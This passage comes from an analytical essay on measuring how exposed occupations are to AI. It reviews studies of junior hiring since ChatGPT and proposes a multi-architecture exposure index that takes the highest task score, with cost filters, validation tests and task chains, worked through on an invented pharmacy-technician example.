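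Massenkoff and McCrory got a similar result with observed exposure. The unemployment gap between their exposed and unexposed groups barely changed after ChatGPT's release, and they estimate that they could have detected a change of about one percentage point. They also followed workers aged 22 to 25 from month to month. These workers started jobs in exposed occupations at a 14% lower rate after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a result only just statistically significant, while older workers saw no such drop.

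Unemployment can stay low even when hiring of beginners is weak, because someone who stays in college or takes a shop job instead doesn't count as unemployed. The household survey also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so people looking for their first job have no exposure score.

### Large firms in America and Europe

If American interest rates or tax law caused the decline, it should be weaker elsewhere. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, in *Across the Atlantic*, used online career profiles of people at about 3,900 large firms in the United States and 2,150 in the European Union, from 2021 to October 2025. For each seniority level, they modelled the number of workers in firm $f$, exposure fifth $q$ and month $t$ as

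$$\log E[y_{f,q,t}] = \alpha_{f,q} + \beta_{f,t} + \gamma_{q,t}$$

where $\alpha_{f,q}$ captures how a firm usually staffs each kind of job, $\beta_{f,t}$ captures anything that affects the whole firm that month, and $\gamma_{q,t}$ is the change in jobs of exposure $q$ relative to the least exposed fifth since October 2022.

By October 2025, $\gamma$ for junior staff in the most exposed fifth was about −5% in the United States and −4% in Europe, and for entry-level staff it was about −3% in both. The similar results are evidence against purely American explanations such as the tax change, but not against interest rates, which also rose in Europe in 2022. The declines are far smaller than 16%, partly because the researchers define junior workers by job level rather than age.

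Their choice of index deserves some suspicion. It combines estimated time shares with the tone of news coverage about AI and each task, and they preferred it partly because it sorted the declines neatly from the least to the most exposed jobs. In their test sample of 30 large firms, the gap between the top and bottom fifths was 10 points on this index and 4 points on the ordinary Eloundou scores. Because they chose the index partly for its fit with the losses, it isn't independent evidence that exposure predicts them. News coverage may also become more negative about a kind of work because employers have already stopped hiring for it.

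### Estimates from the second half of 2026

Newer studies increasingly look at who uses AI instead of whose occupation has a high score. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), drawing on earlier research, compares firms that advertised for staff to build generative AI into their work with firms that did not. It reports that junior employment at the firms that advertised fell about 9% relative to the others within six quarters of early 2023, through slower hiring, while senior employment showed no break.

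*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that firms using AI to write software hired fewer early-career workers from outside, but separations didn't rise. Demand shifted toward people with more experience and advanced degrees, even though AI can help beginners most on individual tasks. The estimates are for firms, not the whole economy. A firm that gains customers through AI may take them from competitors, which then cut jobs.

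*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measures a listed firm's exposure by how closely its share price moves with weekly use of AI agents, systems that carry out work over many steps. Firms one standard deviation higher on this measure had 2.1% lower growth in job adverts over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. Once the model included agent use, AI use in general had no significant relation to adverts. The method uses no task ratings, so it avoids raters' opinions about office work, but share prices reflect investors' opinions, and a technology firm's shares may follow AI demand for reasons unrelated to its staffing.

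*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses US government records that match workers to employers, which cover far more of the economy than one payroll company's data. Tucker reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed combinations of industry and state fell 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mostly because hiring dropped. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy.

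Studies disagree. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) lists some that found declines among young workers in the United States and Sweden, and others that found no distinct fall in junior hiring since language models spread. Frank and colleagues cite Danish research in which nearly everyone in supportive workplaces used chatbots, with no measurable effect on earnings.

### Separating AI from the other causes

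Using older workers as a second control group would be a simple improvement. Subtracting the gap among workers in their forties from the gap among those aged 22 to 25 removes the effect of any shock that hits exposed occupations at all ages. It doesn't remove the effect of a hiring freeze, which hits young workers hardest whatever its cause.

Another test is whether the same scores predict which jobs suffered in earlier downturns. They shouldn't if AI explains why exposed jobs fell behind. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that adverts for exposed jobs also fell more during the slowdown of early 2020, when no company was using generative AI to replace staff. Researchers could run the same check on the 2008 recession and on earlier rises in interest rates.

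The dates when AI became useful for different jobs help separate its effects from those of interest rates better than the date of ChatGPT's release alone. Coding agents became useful before comparable tools for most other office work, so AI should have affected young programmers before young insurance clerks, whereas interest rates would probably have affected both at about the same time. *The Rise of Agents* applied this idea to the release of Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable version of Anthropic's coding agent, and found that job adverts grew 4.7% less over six months at firms one standard deviation more exposed to agents.

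Comparing states can also help separate the effects of AI from other causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped American states by how much their residents use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in those with the lightest. Frank and colleagues generally found no jump after ChatGPT's release, but they noted exceptions in computing jobs in a few states, including California and Washington. Those two states also have many technology firms, so their results can't separate the effect of AI use from that of the technology slump.

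The best available test would follow similar young workers in the same occupation at firms that did and didn't adopt AI, using records of actual use and several years of data from before adoption. Even this comparison could confuse the effects of AI with those of cost cutting, because firms choose whether to adopt and those already cutting costs may adopt sooner. A company could avoid that problem by giving a tool to randomly chosen teams, but this would measure the effect only on its own staff, not on its competitors' staff.

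### What a null result can mean

As with the older indices, partial adoption can hide job losses even when a score correctly identifies an exposed occupation. If firms with 20% of an occupation's jobs adopt a tool and cut those jobs by 10%, employment in the occupation falls by only 2%. According to Eckhardt and Goldschlag, about 9% of American businesses used AI to produce goods or services in mid-2025.

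Whether a study could detect a 2% fall depends on its precision. With a standard error of $\sigma$, the smallest effect that a study will find four times out of five is roughly

$$2.8\,\sigma$$

The American Community Survey's interval for young workers implies a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the survey would often miss a fall smaller than about 5%. Its result is good evidence against a national decline as large as the one in the payroll data, but it can't rule out a small effect. Adding observations doesn't always help. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) examined AI hiring and employment in up to 27 European countries and found that two or three countries supplied most of the information. The smallest effect the study could have detected was 1.8 to 4.5 times the effect it estimated.

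Evenly spread adoption would also hide an effect. Occupation poorly predicts who uses generative AI at work, which means many people in the control group use it too. If AI reduced hiring by the same proportion in both groups, the gap would be zero no matter how many jobs disappeared.

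## What would a measure of several kinds of AI need?

Sorting workers by a language-model score puts packers and drivers in the group that AI supposedly leaves alone. A measure covering several kinds of AI would avoid that mistake, and most of its parts already exist in separate indices. No index described so far has all of them, so putting them together is a proposal, as is everything in the last column of this table:

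| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declared list of architectures | Ten applications in AIOE, 16 robot capabilities in ROE | One dated list that covers software and machines |
| A score for every task and architecture | Eloundou scores for language models, Anthropic's robot levels | Scores for image recognition and for prediction from data, all on one scale |
| Time weights | Estimates from O\*NET's frequency ratings and from a language model | Records of how people in physical jobs spend the day |
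| Separate columns for feasibility, setting, cost and adoption | The first three, for robots | Setting and cost for the other architectures |
| Several raters, checked against performance tests | Panels of seven and nine models, workers' marks for written answers | Equivalent tests for robots and cameras |
| Dated versions | Scheduled updates by Mouchel and colleagues | A way to separate new technology from new raters |
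| Validation | Hiring studies for language models, installation counts for robots | Outcome data for each architecture |

### Tasks in rows, architectures in columns

A measure of several kinds of AI has to start with a list of architectures, because leaving one out has the same effect as scoring it 0 for every job. A reasonable list would be language models, image recognition, robots (including driverless vehicles) and prediction from structured data. Each entry needs a date and a description of the system's inputs and outputs, like the description of a web-browsing agent that Mouchel and colleagues gave their raters.

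The columns also need a common scale. The Eloundou question, whether a technology could halve the time a task takes at equal quality, applies equally well to cameras, robots and chatbots. The existing robot scores measure other things. Anthropic's levels may not count a robot arm that only speeds up a welder, and ROE is a ranking, which can't be added to a share of working time.

Mouchel and colleagues weight tasks by time, using estimates that Bouquet and Sheffi derived from O\*NET survey answers on how relevant each task is and how often workers do it. This is better than weighting every task equally, but how often workers do a task doesn't show how long they spend on it. A technician may spend less time answering forty phone calls than handling one delivery of stock. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did estimate durations, but checked them only in office jobs, so the most useful addition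 would be time diaries from a few dozen physical occupations.

Three of the four architectures are enough to rework the pharmacy technician, with invented scores as before:

| Task | Share of time | Language models | Robots | Vision systems | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters prescriptions and insurance claims | 30% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Counts and packs tablets | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answers customers | 20% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
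| Restocks shelves | 10% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Checks pills by eye | 10% | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Time-weighted total** | | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

### Average, highest score or joint requirement

The average of the three architecture totals is 0.30, which is lower than the score for language models alone. That can't be right, because packing robots and pill cameras don't make the job less exposed. Adding more architectures with low scores would lower the average further. If prediction from structured data scored 0 for all five tasks, including it would cut the average to 0.225.

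Averaging scores makes sense when they estimate the same quantity, such as nine raters' answers to one question about one task. Scores for robots and language models estimate different quantities. Taking the median of several indices, as BLS did for its exposure categories, is therefore reasonable as long as they all cover the same technology. Most of the BLS sources do.

To combine different technologies, it is better to take the highest score for each task and then add up the tasks:

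$$E_o = \sum_t w_{o,t}\, \max_a s_{t,a}$$

Here $s_{t,a}$ is the score of task $t$ for architecture $a$, and $w_{o,t}$ is the task's share of working time in occupation $o$. The technician's score is 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.85. The pill check counts once, at the camera's score of 1, although a language model that reads images also gets 0.5 for it. Anthropic's estimate that robots or language models can affect about 80% of working time also counts an hour only once if both could affect it.

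The highest score has to be taken task by task. The highest of the three totals is only 0.45, because it ignores all the work that language models can't do and other machines can. In general,

$$\max_a \sum_t w_{o,t}\, s_{t,a} \;\le\; E_o \;\le\; \sum_a \sum_t w_{o,t}\, s_{t,a}$$

With only the three published totals for an occupation, a reader can therefore tell only that the combined score lies between the largest total and the sum of all three. For the technician, the range is 0.45 to 0.90. The true figure is near the top because the three architectures mostly suit different tasks.

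Both rules assume that one architecture could do a whole task, but many physical tasks need several capabilities at once. To restock a shelf, a machine has to read the stock list, recognise the boxes and put them in place. Suppose a rater scores how well each architecture does its own part: 1 for a language model reading the list, 1 for a camera recognising the boxes and 0.5 for a robot placing them. The highest score is 1, although neither the language model nor the camera can put a box on the shelf. Scoring whether each architecture could do the task alone has the opposite problem, because the scores can be too low. A task that needs both vision and handling would get 0 for the camera and 0 for a robot without one, even if a robot with a camera does it every day.

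*How exposed is work to robotics?*, the paper behind ROE, acknowledges this problem. Sartor and colleagues treat robot capabilities as separable, so their index can't represent a task that needs several together, and progress in one capability may depend on progress in the others. A better rule scores whole systems and judges each by its weakest required capability:

$$S_t = \max_{b}\; \min_{c \in C_t}\; q_{b,c}$$

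$C_t$ is the set of capabilities that task $t$ needs, $b$ runs over complete systems, including combinations that someone has made work together, and $q_{b,c}$ is how well system $b$ meets the requirement for capability $c$. For restocking, a robot with a camera and a language model gets 0.5, the score of its gripper. Even this overstates what the system can do, because if reading, recognising and placing each succeeded 90% of the time and failed independently, all three would succeed only 73% of the time.

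The joint rule takes more work because someone has to list the capabilities that each of about 19,000 tasks needs. Raters can skip this step if every column describes a complete machine, such as "a mobile robot with cameras and a general control model", and they judge whether that machine could halve the time a task takes. The highest score across the columns then gives the right answer. However, these scores go out of date as soon as someone builds a better combination, whereas a list of requirements stays useful.

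### The OECD's indicators as an input

The OECD has published the most developed list of such requirements, its AI Capability Indicators. More than 50 experts spent five years on them. They rate AI on a scale from 1 to 5 in nine domains of human ability, where 5 means matching people in every respect. To reach a level, a system must show most of its capabilities consistently and reliably. According to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, systems available in November 2024 stood at these levels:

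| Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|
| Language | Social interaction |
| Creativity | Problem solving |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Metacognition and critical thinking |
| Vision | Manipulation |
| | Robotic intelligence |

The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* describes how to connect these levels to O\*NET. Job experts judge what level each task in a sample needs in each domain, and AI and statistical methods extend the judgments to the remaining tasks. Full automation is possible where AI has every capability that a task needs. Where AI has only some of them, a person and a machine might share the task. This is in effect a joint requirement. For example, the OECD tentatively judges that adapting lessons to pupils' needs takes level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving, so a system couldn't fully automate the task just by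 writing perfect lesson plans.

*The OECD AI exposure measure* applied the indicators to whole occupations in 2026. It calculates the gap between what a job needs across the nine domains and what AI can do, and a small gap means high exposure. The results differ a great deal from those of the indices for a single technology. The gaps below come from Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, and the AIOE scores are those in the ROE paper:

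| Job family | OECD gap | AIOE | ROE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Production | 2.0 | −0.80 | 0.98 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 | −0.77 | 0.22 |
| Sales | 2.6 | 0.62 | −1.00 |
| Education and library | 5.8 | 1.02 | −1.45 |
| Legal | 5.8 | 1.39 | −1.43 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 | 0.89 | −1.04 |

Office work is the most exposed on the OECD measure and above average on AIOE. Factory and kitchen work come next on the OECD measure but are well below average on AIOE. Lawyers and teachers score high on AIOE but are among the least exposed on the OECD measure. Part of the reason must be that the OECD measure rates a job as highly exposed only if AI comes close to meeting its requirements in every domain. A lawyer's need for judgment and social understanding therefore lowers the job's exposure, however well a chatbot drafts.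 The table is good evidence that the tilt toward professional work depends on how an index combines capabilities as well as which technology it covers.

The OECD ranking also has weaknesses. The published ratings describe systems such as GPT-4o, and experts rated problem solving at level 2 partly because they considered the language models of 2024 too brittle for level 3. Models have since improved greatly at reasoning. If the exposure measure uses those ratings, it probably overstates how far AI is from being able to do legal and computing work. This is consistent with the OECD's own scenario, in which one more level in the cognitive domains would extend exposure to computing, finance and parts of management.

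A single total also doesn't show which kind of AI progress would close a job's gap. If the index adds up the shortfalls, a job that is three levels short in manipulation has the same total gap as a job that is one level short in each of three cognitive domains. One more level in each of those cognitive domains would close the second job's gap and leave the first unchanged. *The OECD AI exposure measure* reports that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robots and machine vision, so publishing the nine gaps separately would be more useful than publishing the total.

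Another problem with the joint rule is that it combines ratings from different machines. Creativity is rated level 3 because of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, while typical language models were rated level 2. The problem-solving rating comes from specialised planning software, and the manipulation rating from robotic arms in controlled factories. No existing machine reaches the rated level in all nine domains. A gap of zero therefore means that at least one system meets each requirement, but not necessarily the same system. The OECD could fix this by publishing a profile for each type of system as well as the best rating in each domain.

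The indicators also suit a measure of several kinds of AI because they cover vision and manipulation as well as language. They compare AI with human abilities, which change slowly, so the scale doesn't need redefining with each new model. But the experts found relatively few benchmarks for social interaction and no comprehensive one for creativity, so some ratings depend heavily on judgment. The OECD published the indicators as a trial version and plans a full version with a systematic procedure for updates. It describes them as too broad for evaluating specific applications, so they are better for identifying what a task requires than for judging whether a particular robot can do it.

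### Where a machine works and what it costs

A feasible task can still be out of reach for a particular employer. The manipulation rating already accounts for the setting, because level 2 describes a robot in a controlled place with little clutter and no time pressure. The OECD says such robots will still affect jobs wherever people can standardise the objects and surroundings. Anthropic's robot levels make the same distinction for each task. The measure needs a similar column for cameras, since a system that inspects tablets under fixed lighting may fail at a shop counter.

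Cost and setting work best as filters. An employer, or a researcher studying one kind of employer, removes the machines that are too expensive or unsuited to the workplace and then takes the highest score among those that remain:

| Machines that the pharmacy can use | Technician's score |
|---|---|
| All three kinds | 0.85 |
| Language models and vision systems, with robots too expensive | 0.50 |
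| Language models only | 0.45 |

The last row might describe a corner shop with two technicians, where neither a packing robot nor a camera system pays for itself. The builder has to remove technologies that are too expensive before taking the highest score. A camera could do the shop's whole pill check but costs too much, while a language model could help a little and costs almost nothing. If the builder took the highest score first and then dropped whatever was too expensive, the pill check would score 0 instead of 0.5.

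An index should report technical feasibility even for machines that cost too much to use. The gap between the feasibility score of 0.85 and the cost-adjusted score of 0.50 is the part of the job whose exposure depends on the price of robots, which is useful to a pharmacy chain planning ten years ahead. An index that published only 0.50 would jump without warning when prices fell.

A measure should record adoption in its own column rather than multiply the other columns by it. Multiplying feasibility by adoption would give a score of almost 0 both to tasks that robots can't do and to tasks that robots could do but nobody has yet automated. Company surveys already record some adoption by type of AI. *AI adoption matures, but still uneven in OECD firms* (Tilo, 2026) reports that text analysis and natural language generation are firms' most common uses of AI.

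### Tests, versions and outcomes

Several raters should score each cell of the table, because the result can depend on which model does the rating. Raters can also agree and still be wrong, which only tests can detect. For text tasks, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* had workers grade language models' answers. Sartor and colleagues used those grades to estimate the share of tasks that language models complete acceptably, and compared it with AIOE across 22 job families. The two rankings agreed closely (correlation 0.91), but legal work ranked second on AIOE and tenth on the tested measure. About 85% of legal tasks looked suitable for a language model, but models completed only about 42% of all legal tasks acceptably.

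Another model for such tests is the Remote Labor Index, which Lund and colleagues describe. It has AI agents carry out real remote-work projects and measures the share of results that are acceptable. That share was 2.5% when the index appeared in 2025. The figure doesn't indicate how well 2026 agents would do, but running the same projects on each new generation of agents would produce a trend that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a task description.

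Robots and cameras lack an equivalent. A fair test would draw tasks at random from each column of the table, including some that raters scored 0, and time people doing them with and without the machine. If raters' scores of 1 held up in 80% of the language-model trials but only 50% of the robot trials, the raters would be overstating exposure to robots relative to language models, and the builder could correct each column by its own error rate. Testing robots would cost much more than grading written answers, so the sample would have to be small.

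Dated versions matter because AI changes faster than most official statistics. Mouchel and colleagues built their index so that they can re-run it on a schedule and compare any two versions task by task. The comparison still mixes progress in AI with changes of rater. To separate them, a builder can have the new raters also score the old description of the technology. If $S(r,d)$ is the score that raters $r$ give to description $d$, then

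$$S(r_2,d_2)-S(r_1,d_1) = \underbrace{S(r_2,d_2)-S(r_2,d_1)}_{\text{technology}} + \underbrace{S(r_2,d_1)-S(r_1,d_1)}_{\text{raters}}$$

Suppose average exposure was 0.35 in the old version and is 0.40 in the new one, and the new raters give the old description of AI 0.25. The change of 0.05 consists of 0.15 from better technology and −0.10 from stricter raters. This split may be inaccurate if information about newer AI affects how a newer model rates a chatbot from 2023. A few thousand tasks would be enough for the comparison.

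Each column then needs its own check against later events. For robots, researchers can use counts of installed machines; for driverless vehicles, comparisons between cities that allow them and cities that don't; and for language models, surveys of use and hiring records. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI* draws on 2026 surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries, in which few firms reported that AI had played a major part in cutting staff. Surveys like these would be more useful for this check if they also recorded which kind of AI was involved.

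A column should also fail to predict outcomes tied to a different technology. If the language-model scores predicted robot installations as well as the robot scores did, both would probably be measuring something else, such as pay. The negative relation between ROE and AIOE makes this result unlikely, but the same check is worth running on image recognition, whose scores may well correlate with those for language models.

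### Task chains

Even a perfect table treats each task as separate. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows what this misses when the steps of a job follow one another. A person can do a step by hand, use AI for it and check the output, or let AI do several steps in a row, called a chain, and check only the last output. In the paper's example, a data scientist asks AI to draft a report, and AI also finds the data and runs the analysis. The data scientist reads only the report.

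Checking costs about the same however long the chain is, so adding a step costs only some extra risk of error. An invented example from the pharmacy shows how much this matters. Suppose checking a prescription, entering it and preparing the insurance claim take three minutes each by hand, and computing the charge, which comes just before the claim, takes half a minute. AI gets each step right 90% of the time, and the technician needs one minute to check any output and repeats the request if it is wrong. A chain of $k$ steps then takes on average

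$$\frac{1}{0.9^{k}} \text{ minutes}$$

| How the technician works | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Everything by hand | 9.5 |
| AI for the three long steps, each checked separately | 3.8 |
| AI for the first two steps as a chain, the charge by hand, then AI for the claim | 2.8 |
| AI for all four steps as one chain | 1.5 |

A rater who judges the charge by itself should score it 0, because a person does it in half a minute and checking AI's answer takes longer. The firm would still give it to AI, because leaving it to the technician breaks the chain. The three long steps are exposed in every row, but the time saved depends on whether they come one after another. If work that only a person can do came between them, the technician would need about 3.5 minutes, even if AI did the charge and the claim as one chain.

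The benefit also depends heavily on reliability. If AI got each step right only 60% of the time, the full chain would take 7.7 minutes, against 5.5 for separate requests. The full chain becomes the best arrangement somewhere between 60% and 90%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that small improvements in AI may change little for a while and then cause a sudden reorganisation, a jump that an index with a smooth scale can't show.

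Their evidence is encouraging but indirect. They linked the human-rated Eloundou scores to records of Claude use, and took the order of steps from business processes documented by practitioners. Steps that people hand to AI come in unbroken runs more often than they would by chance. Among similar steps, those whose neighbours go to AI are more likely to go to AI too. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, people use AI less in those where the exposed steps are more scattered. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so for occupations the researchers had a language model supply it, then checked the method against documented processes and computer logs of real work. Some workflows may also be more digital throughout, which would produce similar patterns without any chains.

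A measure of several kinds of AI should therefore record the order of tasks as well as their scores. In the pharmacy, prescription entry, packing and pill checking happen in sequence and take up 70% of the day. With all three architectures, machines could do the whole sequence without a break. Without the robot, a person has to do the packing between the computer's task and the camera's. Demirer and colleagues studied software, so extending the idea to chains that mix several kinds of AI is a guess, but a factory line works in much the same way.

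### The last tenth of a job

Adding up tasks also gives little idea of what happens to the work that remains. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the economist Joshua Gans, starts from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. But if workers used to spend 90% of their time on the automated tasks, each can now produce ten times as much, so employment will fall unless customers buy ten times as much or workers spend the freed time on something customers value. In general, when machines take over a share $x$ of the time, output per worker has to grow by a factor of $1/(1-x)$.

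Gans gives a reason to expect some growth in value. In many jobs the result is worthless unless every part goes well, and the quality of each part depends on the attention it gets. Suppose a worker divides one day between two such tasks, and the value of the result is the product of the time spent on each. An even split gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does the first task with quality $m$, the worker can spend the whole day on the second, and the value is $m$ × 1. At $m = 0.5$, the quality the worker achieved before, the value doubles. At $m = 0.2$ it falls below 0.25, and a sensible firm leaves the task with the worker. An index that adds up exposed tasks gives an exposure of one half in both cases.

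Which tasks remain also affects pay. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who did similar work forty years ago but have since diverged. Gans explains that if software takes over the routine part of a job, the remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people qualify and wages can rise while employment falls. If it takes over the expert part, more people can do the remaining work, and employment may rise as wages fall. Lund and colleagues report that Klein Teeselink and Carey tested this distinction on hundreds of millions of job adverts in 39 countries and found that automation predicts stagnant wages and job losses only when it lowers the expertise a job needs.

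In the pharmacy, the work that remains at a score of 0.85 is mostly half of the customer questions and half of the restocking. A technician who knows insurance codes by heart loses that advantage, while one who is good with worried customers may gain. Demand is unlikely to grow much, because doctors decide how many prescriptions to write. Whether the owner keeps the same staff depends on whether the shop can earn money from longer conversations with customers, which no exposure score measures.

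The best response is to keep such questions out of the score and attach information that helps answer them. Gans suggests pairing exposure scores with data on how workers spend their time before and after adoption, the quality of the remaining tasks, and adverts for new specialist roles. A builder could now add a column to the table marking which tasks need the most expertise. Autor (2026) argues in his lecture slides, *LAIbor Economics*, that exposure to automation is "not a sufficient statistic" for what happens to workers.

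### Objections to the design

Using the highest score across architectures avoids the need to weight them, however many columns the builder adds. Dividing the list more finely doesn't affect the result either. Splitting robots into two columns with the same scores changes nothing, whereas ROE's four manipulation entries give manipulation more influence on its sum. Cost and setting are filters, so they need no weights. The half credit for tasks that need software not yet built is still arbitrary, as is the line between affordable and too expensive, so the builder should publish results for several values of each.

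Extra columns do cause a different problem. Suppose a task is out of reach for every architecture, and a rater wrongly gives it a 1 in each column with a probability of 10%. With $k$ columns, the chance that the highest score is wrong is

$$1 - 0.9^{k}$$

If each cell has a 10% chance of wrongly getting a 1, the chance of at least one such mistake is 27% across three columns and 57% across eight. The highest score therefore overstates exposure more as the list of architectures gets longer. If three independent raters vote on each cell, the error rate per cell falls to 2.8% and the chance of a mistake across three columns falls to about 8%. Models used as raters share many of their mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller. It would help more to give a cell a 1 only when someone can name a system that has done the task. Keeping the list of architectures short would also reduce the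 risk of error.

The robot scores would be the least reliable in the table. They come from demonstrations and from one model's inferences about similar tasks, and there are no trials in ordinary workplaces to check them against, which is a good reason to publish a range. If nobody knew whether robots could pack tablets or restock shelves, the technician's score would be somewhere between 0.50, with robots at 0 for both tasks, and 0.85, with the scores in the table. Leaving robots out because the data are thin has the same effect as scoring them 0 on both tasks, so the reader would see 0.50 without being told about the uncertainty.

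A single-technology index is clearer for questions about one technology. Economists who study the effect of ChatGPT need the language-model column to decide which jobs it could affect, and adding robots to that score would blur the comparison. A separate robot column would still help them, because they could use it to remove packers and drivers from the control group. Likewise, the technician's 0.45 is the right number for a pharmacy owner deciding whether to pay for a chatbot, as long as the column is labeled "language models" and not "AI".
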